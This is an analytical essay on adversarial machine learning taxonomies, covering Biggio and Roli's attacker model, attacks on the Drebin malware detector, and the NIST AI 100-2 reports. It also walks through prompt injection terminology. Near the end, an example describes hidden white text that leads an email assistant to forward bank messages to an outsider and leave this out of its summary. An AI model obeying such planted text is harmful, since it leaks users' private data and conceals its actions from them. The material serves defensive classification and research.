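Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker always knows something. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and so roughly what it was trained on. The attacker also has to know, or find out, what kind of change could affect the verdict. If the detector runs each program and monitors its behaviour, for example, adding code that never runs won't change the verdict.

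The attack itself is then an optimisation problem. Let $D_c$ be the attacker's starting material, such as a piece of malware or a batch of poisoned examples, and let $\Phi(D_c)$ be every version of it that the attacker is able to produce. The attacker chooses

$$D_c^\star \in \underset{D_c' \in \Phi(D_c)}{\arg\max}\ A(D_c', \theta)$$

where $A$ measures how well the attack works, as far as the attacker can tell. The formula covers both poisoning and evasion. It also puts knowledge and capability in different places, since knowledge affects the estimate $A$ and capability sets the limits of $\Phi$.

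An attack can fail because the attacker knows too little or can change too little. In one example, a malicious app scores 2.0 above a detector's threshold, and its author can add two harmless features from a list of three, which lower the score by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights adds the first two, and the app gets through with a score 0.1 below the threshold. A second attacker estimates the reductions as 1.0, 0.3 and 0.6, so he adds the first and third, and the app remains 0.7 above the threshold. A third knows the weights exactly but can't add the first feature without breaking the app, so its score remains 1.0 above the threshold.

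Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier against attacks of increasing strength, meaning larger sets $\Phi$, and plotting its accuracy at each step. A classifier that is more accurate than another with no attacker may lose accuracy much faster as attacks get stronger.

### Three uses of "white-box"

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it queries, and a grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between. Biggio and Roli use the terms similarly.

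Other papers define these terms differently. In *SoK* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has "some information" about the model or its training data. An attacker who knows that a spam filter uses naive Bayes, but not the weight of any word, is white-box by their definition and grey-box by NIST's. In *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a "zero-knowledge" adversary has the network's architecture and parameters but doesn't know that anyone has added a defence. A claim that an attack works in the black-box setting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information the attacker had.

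Papernot and colleagues also looked at how far into the system an attacker can reach. A car's vision system turns a physical sign into a camera image, the image into numbers, the numbers into a label and the label into braking. Many evasion experiments let the attacker edit the numbers directly, whereas someone at the roadside can alter only the sign. An attack can work without direct access to the numbers. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and an object recognition model still misclassified the photographs.

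During training, the weakest attacker can only read the data, which is enough to train a substitute model and test attacks on it. Stronger attackers can inject new examples or modify existing ones, and the strongest can corrupt the learning algorithm. In the 2018 version, Papernot and colleagues added a trust model, which describes how far the defender trusts the data's owners, the system's builders, its users and outsiders. A malicious user may be able to inject examples, while a dishonest training contractor could corrupt the algorithm.

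### Partial knowledge in the FAIL model

A single scale from black to white can't describe most commercial systems. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe a malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data and a mixture of published and secret features. They found one paper whose black-box attacker knows all the features, and another whose black-box attacker sees only the raw files. Their alternative, the FAIL model, describes an attacker in four respects:

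- **Features:** which features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithms:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, whether or not it is the victim's.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can modify.

The fourth is the main departure from earlier lists of knowledge. An attacker may know that a detector checks a file's reputation but be unable to improve it, and the features he can't change may cancel out the effect of those he can. Features also depend on one another. Someone who posts tweets to shift the frequency of certain words also raises the number of tweets, which the detector may count separately.

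When Suciu and colleagues weakened the attacker in several of these respects, an existing evasion attack worked less well than earlier tests had suggested. Those tests usually varied only one thing, often the algorithm, but security companies tend to keep secret the features their models use.

They also built a poisoning attack, StingRay, that works with partial knowledge. To get a malicious app accepted, the attacker takes harmless apps that resemble it, copies some of its features into them and submits them as clean-label poison, which the defender will mark as harmless. Before submitting each one, the attacker trains a model on his own data to measure how much damage the example does, and discards any that do too much. RONI performs nearly the same check. It relies on the attacker not having the defender's training set, but an attacker with similar data can run a similar test in advance.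 StingRay got past RONI and two other defences, one of them a version of RONI that Suciu and colleagues had adapted to detect errors on the target.

### One detector, several attackers

Researchers have attacked the Android malware detector Drebin at every level of attacker knowledge. Drebin records which permissions, system calls, network addresses and similar features an app contains, and adds up a weight for each. On 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps collected between 2010 and 2012, it caught 94% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1%.

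The scale starts with an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) simulated one with DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to stop competitors from reading it. DexGuard was not designed to evade Drebin, so any evasion would have been accidental.

In *Android HIV*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested four attackers with partial knowledge of a malware detector. All four know which features the detector uses. One knows nothing else, one also has the training data, one can also submit apps and see the verdicts, and one has both advantages. The attackers train a neural network as a substitute for the detector, calculate a small change that fools the substitute, and make that change in the app's files without damaging what the malware does. Against the attacker with both advantages, the share of malware that the Drebin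 detector caught fell from 97% to 1%. With only the feature list, about 60% of the altered malware still evaded detection. The results and the apps are old, so they don't predict the success rate against a current commercial product. But they show how much an attacker can do without altering the detector.

The queries help because they tell the attacker when to stop. In the same study's attack on MaMaDroid, a detector that models sequences of system calls, an attacker with access keeps altering the app until MaMaDroid itself accepts it. An attacker without access can only continue until the substitute accepts it, and then hope. One remedy is to overshoot. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the substitute's score for class $i$ and $t$ the true class. One version of the attack minimises, along with the size of the change,

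$$\max\bigl(Z_t(x) - \max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x),\ -\kappa\bigr)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the objective does not reward going past the substitute's decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the wrong class leads by that margin, so the result may still fool the real detector if it differs somewhat from the substitute.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) assumed an attacker with the most knowledge, covering all four items in Biggio and Roli's list. It attacked both Drebin and a hardened variant, Sec-SVM, which spreads the weights more evenly over the features. Suppose an app scores 3 above the threshold. If the most useful harmless features each lower the score by 1.5, the attacker needs to add only two. If no feature lowers it by more than 0.3, the attacker needs at least ten. Sec-SVM limits the effect of each change and doesn't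 rely on secrecy, so even an attacker with full knowledge has to make more changes.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it was built on one model and also works on another. For two linear models the cost of using the wrong one is easy to work out. Say the real detector has weights $w$ and gives an input the score $s$, and the attacker moves the input directly against the weights of a substitute. If the angle between the two sets of weights is $\varphi$, the distance needed to cross the real boundary is

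$$\frac{s}{\lVert w \rVert \cos\varphi}$$

An attacker who knows $w$ has $\varphi = 0$. At 60 degrees the change must be twice as large as at 0, and at 90 degrees no change in that direction will work. The substitute's weights only need to point in roughly the same direction as $w$.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019) identifies two main factors in transfer, for both poisoning and evasion. One is the target's own vulnerability, which in the linear case is the size of $\lVert w \rVert$ relative to $s$. The other is the complexity of the surrogate. A plausible reason is that a very flexible surrogate learns quirks of the attacker's own data, so its weights point in directions that the target's don't.

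Transfer is also the reason that hiding a model protects it less than its owner might expect. Attackers who would rather not build a substitute can estimate the model's gradient from its answers. If the service returns a confidence score $c(x)$, two queries give the slope for one number in the input:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{c(x + h e_i) - c(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number. Estimating one complete gradient for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would take 301,056 queries, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for an evasion, and some need only the predicted label.

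### NIST's capabilities, and whether "label limit" is one

NIST lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive AI and four for attackers of generative AI.

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training examples | The same |
| Model control | Plant a trigger in the parameters, or send false updates in federated learning | Change parameters through a fine-tuning service or openly released weights |
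| Query access | Submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores | Submit prompts and receive outputs |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs at deployment | Not listed |
| Source code control | Alter the algorithm's code or a library that it uses | Not listed |
| Label limit | Work without control over training labels | Not listed |
| Resource control | Not listed | Modify documents or web pages that the model reads at run time |

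The generative list splits "testing data control" into query access, for the person who types the prompt, and resource control, for the person who wrote a document that the model retrieves. This split is sensible because they are usually different people. Leaving out source code control is harder to justify, since a tampered library can damage a language model as easily as a spam filter.

Query access to a generative model varies by service. Some services let users adjust the randomness of the output or the chance of particular tokens. Some also return the probability of each token, which gives an attacker more information per query.

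"Label limit" is the only item on NIST's list of attacker capabilities that restricts what the attacker can do. NIST says that it serves "to restrict adversarial control over the labels of training samples", and it applies to clean-label poisoning. In Biggio and Roli's formula it is a constraint, because it makes the set $\Phi$ smaller.

The oddity matters because NIST's diagram connects each attack to the capabilities it requires. Clean-label poisoning doesn't require a limit on the attacker's control of labels, since an attacker who controls the labels can leave them correct. Read literally, the diagram implies that a defender could stop clean-label poisoning by letting outsiders choose the labels. Renaming the item "label control" would solve the problem, because poisoning with false labels would require it and clean-label poisoning wouldn't.

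### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

Most evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attackers rarely do. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found are one example. NIST also describes attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used to check benefit claims. ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or showed it deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

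Suciu and colleagues add that most security-critical systems are proprietary, so an experiment that gives the attacker the model's parameters may measure a threat that hardly anyone faces. Chen and colleagues also thought a real attacker was unlikely to know a detector's algorithm completely.

The usual defense of white-box tests is that they measure the worst case. NIST gives this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, though it calls black-box attacks the most practical. Attackers can also learn the details of a model that was meant to stay secret. Papernot and colleagues note that companies compress large models to run on phones, where an attacker may be able to reverse engineer them. Attackers can also use methods that someone else worked out. Biggio and Roli describe how automatic tools, such as phishing kits, have let people with little skill carry out stealthier attacks.

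Research on detectors for malicious PDF files shows what can go wrong without such tests. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier. They supposed that the classifier was robust because its feature transformation was hard to invert. Biggio and colleagues realised that the strategy suited linear classifiers, and that the gradient shows which changes matter in a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

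The evidence about real attackers supports dealing with masks and cropped images first, but it is weak evidence that a defence works, because attackers may switch to other methods once simple tricks fail.

A fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST counts knowledge of the defence as part of the white-box setting. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later got past 13 published defences. In 2025, researchers found that many published defences for language models also failed against adaptive attackers.

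Full knowledge of a model doesn't guarantee the strongest attack, because the attacker also has to use that knowledge well. Some defences happen to hide or flatten the model's gradient, so attacks that follow the gradient fail and the model looks robust. Attackers broke defensive distillation, an early defence for neural networks, by calculating changes to inputs on a smoother substitute model and then using them against the defended model. In such cases an attacker with less knowledge can do better than one with more, and a tester who tries only the direct white-box attack will overestimate the model's robustness.

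## How the NIST reports of 2024 and 2025 combine the categories

A full description of an attack has to cover its stage, the property it breaks, and what the attacker knows and controls. Between October 2019 and March 2025, NIST published four documents in which it developed a scheme that combines these.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

The first document was a 2019 draft, NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and her four co-authors listed affiliations with NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. NIST first asked for comments by 16 December 2019, and its page for the draft later gave the deadline as 30 January 2020. NCCoE was still reviewing the comments at the end of 2020, and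 no final version followed.

In March 2023 NIST replaced the draft with a new one by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. They thanked commenters from the US Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, several universities and Google, but did not say what the comments had changed. Their draft had one figure for all AI systems. NIST took comments on the new draft until 30 September 2023.

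The January 2024 edition was the first to treat generative AI separately. It also had two more authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. People cite the edition as 2023 or 2024 because its number, NIST AI 100-2e2023, contains the previous year.

For the March 2025 edition, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of NIST's US AI Safety Institute joined the four earlier authors. NIST uploaded a corrected file a week after publication, mainly to update the authors' affiliations.

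Both editions are voluntary guidance, and NIST says that the document sets no legal standard and does not have the force of law. NIST hopes that other standards and practice guides will adopt its terms. It doesn't claim that the report is complete, since it counted more than 11,354 references on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. When it released the 2025 edition, NIST said that it planned to update the report every year. In late 2026, its page for the report was still dated March 2025 and had no notice of a replacement.

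### Five dimensions and one figure

NIST classifies an attack by:

1. the type of AI system, predictive or generative
2. the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts
3. the attacker's goals and objectives, meaning the property that the attacker wants to break
4. the attacker's capabilities and access
5. the attacker's knowledge

The 2023 draft had only the last four dimensions. The section on predictive AI in the current edition also lists four, because it covers only one type of system. NIST also discusses the kind of data, such as images, text or network traffic, but does not make it a dimension.

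The line between predictive and generative systems is not always clear. Statisticians would call the naive Bayes spam filter a generative model, because it estimates how often each word occurs in each class of mail, but in NIST's scheme it is predictive, because it outputs a label. NIST also notes that generative models can do predictive work, such as judging whether a text is favourable.

Suppose a company uses a language model as its spam filter, and a spammer hides an instruction in an advertisement telling the model to classify it as legitimate. In the predictive half of the scheme, this attack is evasion, and NIST's suggested defences include training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the generative half, it is indirect prompt injection, and NIST suggests filtering instructions out of third-party text or marking that text as untrusted. Both classifications are correct,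 so an analyst who looks in only one half will miss some of the defences.

NIST's figure for predictive AI has three separate circles, each with an attacker's objective at its centre: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. The outer ring lists capabilities that an attacker can use to reach that objective, and lines connect each capability to the classes of attack that need it. In the integrity circle, for example, control of the testing data leads to evasion, and control of the training data leads to targeted poisoning. In the privacy circle, query access leads to a single label for reconstruction, membership inference and property inference, because all three need that capability.

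NIST's explanation of the figure does not distinguish attacks that need two capabilities together from attacks that can use either of two. A backdoor normally needs control of both the training and the testing data, but NIST says that an attacker can also plant one by changing the source code, particularly if the victim has outsourced the training. The separate circles also suggest that an attack has one objective, although NIST describes "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks", in which an attacker instructs a generative system to gather information about its users and leak it.

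The figure doesn't show the stage or the attacker's knowledge separately. If the dimensions were independent, predictive AI alone would have 108 combinations (two stages, three objectives, six capabilities and three levels of knowledge), even with only one capability per attack. NIST names 13 classes of attack on predictive AI. Most of the other combinations either make no sense, such as controlling the training data after training has finished, or add nothing to the name of the attack.

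### Classifying a poisoned traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a public collection of labelled photographs of traffic signs. An attacker has contributed photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker and labelled them as speed limit signs. After the developer deploys the classifier, the attacker puts the same sticker on a real stop sign, and the classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

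1. **System type.** The classifier picks one of a fixed set of labels, so it is predictive.
2. **Stage.** The attacker tampers with the examples before training, so this is a training-time attack, although the harm comes at deployment.
3. **Objective.** The classifier still reads ordinary signs correctly, so other users have not lost the service. It gives the answer the attacker wants on signs with the sticker, which makes this an integrity violation.
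4. **Capabilities.** The attacker controls some of the training data and its labels, and later controls the testing data by placing the sticker on a real sign.
5. **Knowledge.** The attacker can download the public photographs but doesn't know the model's design or parameters, so this is a grey-box attack.

The class is backdoor poisoning, and its identifier in the 2025 edition is NISTAML.023 (the letters stand for NIST and adversarial machine learning). Changing one detail at a time gives a different class:

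| Change | Class | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot choose the labels | Clean-label backdoor | .021 |
| There is no sticker, and the classifier learns to misread one particular sign | Targeted poisoning | .024 |
| The attacker adds so many false labels that the classifier is unreliable on all signs | Data poisoning | .013 |
| The attacker edits the parameters of the trained classifier | Model poisoning | .026 |
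| The attacker publishes a classifier that already has the backdoor, and the developer downloads it | Supply-chain model poisoning | .051 |
| The attacker leaves training alone and finds stickers that fool the finished classifier | Evasion | .022 |

Eykholt and colleagues carried out the last attack with black and white stickers on road signs.

The attacker's objective and capabilities determined almost all of these classes. The capabilities also determined the stage, since an attacker who alters training data must act before or during training. The attacker's knowledge made no difference here, and the original attack would still be backdoor poisoning if the attacker had known everything about the model. Knowledge affects only one class in the predictive list, black-box evasion.

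### What became of the 2006 categories

NIST says it wants to create a standard terminology that "unifies existing work". It cites the FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues for partial knowledge and says a framework by Cinà and colleagues inspired its classification of poisoning. The table compares the 2006 scheme with NIST's current one.

| 2006 scheme | NIST, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Causative attack | Training-time attack, in several forms of poisoning | Renamed, and widened to include tampering with the model or its code |
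| Exploratory attack | Deployment-time attack, including evasion, energy-latency, privacy and prompting attacks | Renamed and divided |
| Integrity violation | Integrity violation, by evasion or by targeted, backdoor or model poisoning | Name kept, definition changed |
| Availability violation | Availability breakdown, by data or model poisoning, energy-latency attacks or prompting | Name kept, definition changed |
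| Targeted or indiscriminate | No dimension, though "targeted poisoning" survives as a class | Dropped as an axis |
| Assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Turned from an assumption into a dimension |
| No category for privacy | Privacy compromise, by extraction, reconstruction, or membership or property inference | Added, following the 2011 scheme |
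| No category for misuse | Misuse enablement, for generative AI only | Added in January 2024 as "abuse" and renamed in 2025 |
| No axis for capabilities or system type | Two dimensions | Added |

NIST dropped specificity in two steps. The 2023 draft and the January 2024 edition had no specificity dimension, but both still defined an availability attack as "an indiscriminate attack against ML", which excluded narrow attacks. The 2025 definition omits "indiscriminate" and concerns other people's access to the service. An attacker who teaches a worm detector to block one legitimate service therefore causes an availability breakdown under the 2025 definition, though this attack had no obvious place under the earlier one.

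### What changed between the two editions

These are the main differences in content apart from the treatment of prompting and misuse:

| Subject | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of attacks | None | Identifiers for 23 classes under five headings |
| Supply chain of generative AI | Deserialisation flaws and poisoning | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| Attacks outside the laboratory | No separate sections | One section on evasion and one on poisoning |
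| Agents | One item in a list of deployment practices | A short section |
| Tests for weaknesses in generative AI | No separate section | A section on benchmarks |
| Open and closed models | A section | No separate section |

Deserialisation is loading a saved object, such as a model, from a file. In several common model formats, including Python's pickle, a file can contain code that runs when somebody loads the file. An attacker can therefore publish a model that gives good answers but takes over the computer of anyone who loads it. In 2024 NIST described this flaw and recommended scanning model files and using a safer format, such as safetensors.

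The 2025 edition leaves the flaw out, probably because NIST narrowed the report's scope. Of supply-chain attacks, it now covers only those that exploit the "statistical and data-based properties" of machine learning, and it leaves the rest to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A malicious pickle file does not exploit these properties, since it would work just as well without a model in it. The narrower scope probably also explains why NIST dropped source code control from its list of capabilities for attackers of generative AI. Its 2024 example of that capability was wrapping a harmless model in malicious code.

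NIST does not apply the limit strictly. For predictive AI, it still lists source code control and describes supply-chain poisoning as poisoning with "malicious code". It also keeps a model extraction attack that uses Rowhammer, a hardware flaw in which repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip changes bits in a neighbouring part. The attack steals a model, but Rowhammer itself has nothing to do with statistics.

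The narrower scope is defensible, because specialists in software security already track deserialisation flaws. But a company that uses the 2025 report as its only checklist for downloaded models would look for backdoors but could miss code that runs when an employee opens the file. NIST says organisations should consider the whole attack surface, including software, networks and storage.

The section on poisoning outside the laboratory describes the attacks on the chatbot Tay and on Gmail's spam filter, along with a third incident involving VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the family. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but attackers had that control in these cases because all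 three systems kept learning from new data after release.

The section on real evasion attacks includes both incidents, like the ID.me fraud, and demonstrations, such as researchers' attacks on ProofPoint's email protection and on a detector for malware traffic. NIST notes that the demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals, so they are evidence of weaknesses rather than of what attackers do.

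The new section on agents defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output, for example by calling a function, and feeds the result back into the next prompt. NIST says that agents are vulnerable to the same attacks as other generative systems, but that the consequences are worse because a hijacked agent can run code or send out data. In March 2025, it described research on agent security as in its early stages. The section adds no new attack class or identifier, so an analyst has to record a hijacked agent under prompt injection.

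NIST also organises the two halves of the 2025 edition differently. It groups attacks on predictive AI by technique, as evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and attacks on generative AI by how the attacker gets in, through the supply chain, the system's own prompt or a document that the system reads. NIST's announcement of the edition instead lists "evasion, poisoning, privacy, and misuse attacks" for generative AI, although the generative part of the index has no entry for evasion.

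### Testing the identifiers

NIST introduced the identifiers to help readers navigate the report and refer to attacks. The first two digits give a heading: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply chain. The third digit numbers the class, so .024 should be the fourth class under integrity. This works for targeted poisoning but not for several other techniques:

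| Technique | Identifiers | Headings in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | .011, .026 and .051 | Availability, integrity and supply chain, with one identifier for each |
| Data poisoning | .013 | Availability and, for generative AI, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Integrity and, for generative AI, privacy |
| Indirect prompt injection | .015 | Availability, integrity and privacy |
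| Prompt injection | .018 | Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | None | None, though it is in the figure for generative AI |

Model poisoning has a different identifier under each heading, whereas prompt injection has the same identifier under four headings, so counts of incidents by identifier are not comparable. Suppose a company records ten cases of prompt injection, seven in which users got round restrictions on a chatbot and three in which they manipulated an agent's tools. All ten get .018, which doesn't show the difference in objective. Ten cases of model poisoning could be spread over three identifiers, and somebody would have to combine them to see that the technique was the same.

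The company could avoid this by recording the heading together with the class. It would record the seven cases as .04 with .018 and the three as .02 with .018. If NIST required such pairs, model poisoning would need only one identifier.

The classes also overlap because some names describe a technique and others a result. A user who gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt has used prompt injection (.018) and achieved prompt extraction (.035), and NIST describes the attack again in a passage with the identifier for data extraction (.038). The VirusTotal incident also seems to fit two classes. The attackers did not control the labels, which suggests clean-label poisoning (.012), and they wanted the service to misclassify one family of ransomware, which suggests targeted poisoning (.024). NIST does not assign an identifier to this or any other real incident it describes.

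Some identifiers are missing from the index or point to the wrong place. The text uses .016 for attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection and .017 for planted instructions that make a model do a time-consuming task first, but neither is in the index. Model extraction is in the figure for generative AI but not in the generative part of the index, although NIST reports that Carlini and colleagues extracted some of the parameters of commercial language models.

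The index lists .037, "Training Data Attacks", as a privacy compromise. In the text, the same identifier marks a paragraph on poisoning and other training-time attacks. The material on how a model can leak its training data is under .038. The 2024 figure also used the label "Training Data Attacks", so the index entry may be a leftover.

In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on page x, the first page of the index, and said that a future update or revision would correct it. That page contains the whole predictive list, so an organisation that stores these identifiers in its own database should also store the class name and the edition, in case a correction changes the identifiers.

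### Supply chain: an objective or a route

The index puts "Supply Chain Attacks" on the same level as availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The other four headings are objectives an attacker may have, while a supply chain attack is a way to reach them. NIST's explanation of attackers' objectives does not include supply chain attacks, and neither figure has a circle for them.

In one of NIST's examples, the Dropout Attack, the attacker gets in through the supply chain and has an objective from the main list. Neural network training often uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. In the attack, somebody who supplies part of the training software manipulates these random choices so that the finished model performs worse on classes the attacker has chosen. The objective is an integrity violation,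 or possibly an availability breakdown if the classes are common enough.

The text and the index also differ on which attacks they place under supply chain. In the text on generative AI, the section on supply-chain attacks covers both data poisoning and model poisoning, and includes the purchase of expired domains that a training dataset still points to. The index lists only model poisoning under supply chain.

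A supply chain heading is still useful in practice. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model may not know its purpose, especially if it hasn't found the trigger. The company then can't classify the attack under integrity, privacy or misuse, but it knows where the model came from and can warn other users. Those users may be at risk even if they have trained the model further, since backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training in research that NIST cites. The best response also depends on the attack's route. For supply chain attacks, a company can check where its models come from and design its systems so that an untrustworthy model can't do much harm.

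To run a model on a phone or a cheaper computer, developers often quantise it, which means storing its parameters with less precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 32. Rounding changes the parameters slightly. If the only permitted values are multiples of 0.5, then 0.24 becomes 0 and 0.26 becomes 0.5, although the two were almost equal. NIST cites research showing that an attacker can exploit common quantisation methods to produce a language model that appears harmless at full precision and becomes harmful after quantisation. A company could therefore test the original model, find nothing wrong, and then make it harmful by quantising it.

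NIST gives this attack no class of its own. The closest is supply-chain model poisoning, which describes only how the model reached the victim. A clearer scheme would treat supply chain as part of the attacker's access, which is already the fourth dimension, and let an analyst enter "unknown" as the objective until someone finds out what the altered model does.

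## Prompt injection and the older categories

An attacker can often control what a language model does by putting a sentence in the text it reads, without poisoning the model or tampering with its supply chain. Developers intend retrieved documents as material for the model to work on, but the documents reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the instructions, so the model may act on a sentence in them as if the developer or the user had written it.

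In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. The article gives the example of a recruiter whose system tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight than retrieved text, but this tendency is learned, like the weights of a spam filter, and it fails on some inputs.

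The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C links to two early accounts, a September 2022 post by the programmer Simon Willison and one by the company Preamble about OpenAI's model GPT-3. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct injection, by the user, and indirect injection, by a third party.

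Greshake and colleagues, in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They argued that attackers can remotely reach the users of an application that retrieves outside text and can call other software. They derived a taxonomy of possible attacks from computer security principles, and demonstrated attacks on applications they had built themselves and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. NIST takes most of its examples of indirect injection from this work. In one, planted text made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In another, the planted text was an instruction to persuade users to reveal their real names, then send those names to the attacker.

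### Names for attacks on a prompt

The 2025 NIST report uses five terms to describe attacks, some of which depend on who the attacker is and others on what the attacker wants.

| Term | Attacker | Defining feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting attack | The system's own user | The attack arrives in the user's prompts | Getting a chatbot to print database rows that it should only summarise |
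| Direct prompt injection | The system's own user | The prompt works against instructions with higher trust, such as the system prompt | Getting a shop's chatbot to approve a refund that its standing instructions forbid |
| Jailbreak | The system's own user | The aim is to get round restrictions on the model's output | Getting a model to write malware that it would normally refuse to write |
| Prompt extraction | Usually the system's own user | The aim is to obtain the system prompt | Copying the instructions behind a rival's paid service |
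| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The instructions are in material that the system reads | Hiding a line in a CV |

The first term covers the next two and most cases of the fourth. A jailbreak is not always a direct prompt injection. Someone can jailbreak an openly released model that has no system prompt, because its refusals come from training. This is not an injection, because the prompt contains no higher-trust instructions to work against. The refund example is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it makes the system take an action without making the model write anything it would normally refuse to write.

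Prompt extraction can be simple. NIST reports that a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. In the 2024 edition, NIST had written "all" combinations. Operators can defend against extraction by comparing the model's output with the system prompt before the user sees it, but NIST says nobody has rigorously proved such defences.

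The 2024 edition used "direct prompt injection" as the general term for a user injecting text "intended to alter the behavior of the LLM", and it defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection for the purpose of abuse. Read literally, the general definition covers a user who asks for an answer in French. "Injection" also describes many jailbreaks poorly, since a person who talks a model out of a refusal hasn't inserted anything into somebody else's instructions. The 2025 edition doesn't explain why it introduced "direct prompting attack", but the new term avoids both problems by defining the attack by its source, and it leaves "injection" for prompts that compete with more trusted text. The 2024 edition listed two goals for these attacks, abuse and invading privacy. The 2025 edition added a third, attacking integrity, which a user may do by manipulating the tools that an agent calls.

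NIST did not apply the change consistently. The section on direct prompting attacks has the identifier .018, which the index lists as "Prompt Injection", and the advice on defences still uses the term "direct prompt injections". In the section on indirect injection, NIST writes that a third party may use a jailbreak to replace the system prompt, although by its own definition only the primary user can carry out a jailbreak.

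Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) divide the subject differently. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they use "prompt injection" only for instructions from a third party. They describe jailbreaks, in which the user is the adversary, as a fundamentally different problem. The refund example has no clear name in their usage.

"Agent hijacking" is also ambiguous. The documentation for *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's software for testing such attacks, defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the same institute under its later name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats the two terms as synonyms. The narrower definition is more useful, because a hidden sentence that only makes a chatbot summarise a report wrongly is an indirect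 injection but does not hijack an agent.

### An email assistant that forwards private mail

Suppose an employee's email program includes a language-model assistant that can search, read and send messages. An outsider emails the employee and includes, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the assistant to send the latest messages from the company's bank to an outside address. The next morning the employee asks the assistant to summarize new mail.

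1. The program gives the model the system prompt, a description of the tools and the employee's request. The model responds with a call to the tool that fetches new messages.
2. The program fetches the messages and adds their text to the sequence. The hidden sentence is invisible to the employee but is ordinary text to the program.
3. The model's next outputs are calls that search for the bank's messages and send them to the outsider.
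4. The program carries out those calls from the employee's account.
5. The model writes the summary that the employee asked for and does not mention the forwarded mail.

NIST describes a case of this kind from Greshake and colleagues and explains why agents are exposed to it. The results of each action go back to the model, so outside text can influence an action, and that action can bring in more outside text.

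The attack is exploratory on the influence axis of the 2006 scheme, because the model's training is finished and the outsider doesn't change it. But the 2006 definition of an exploratory attack involves discovering information about the learner, and this outsider learns about the employee's bank. The 2010 definition involves exploiting misclassifications, and the model hasn't classified anything.

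The security violation is harder to classify. The two violations from 2006 are defined by classification errors, so neither describes an assistant that works normally but also forwards some mail. The closest match is the privacy violation that Huang and colleagues added in 2011, which compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. However, that violation refers to information obtained from the learner, and this learner contained no information about the mail until the program fetched it.

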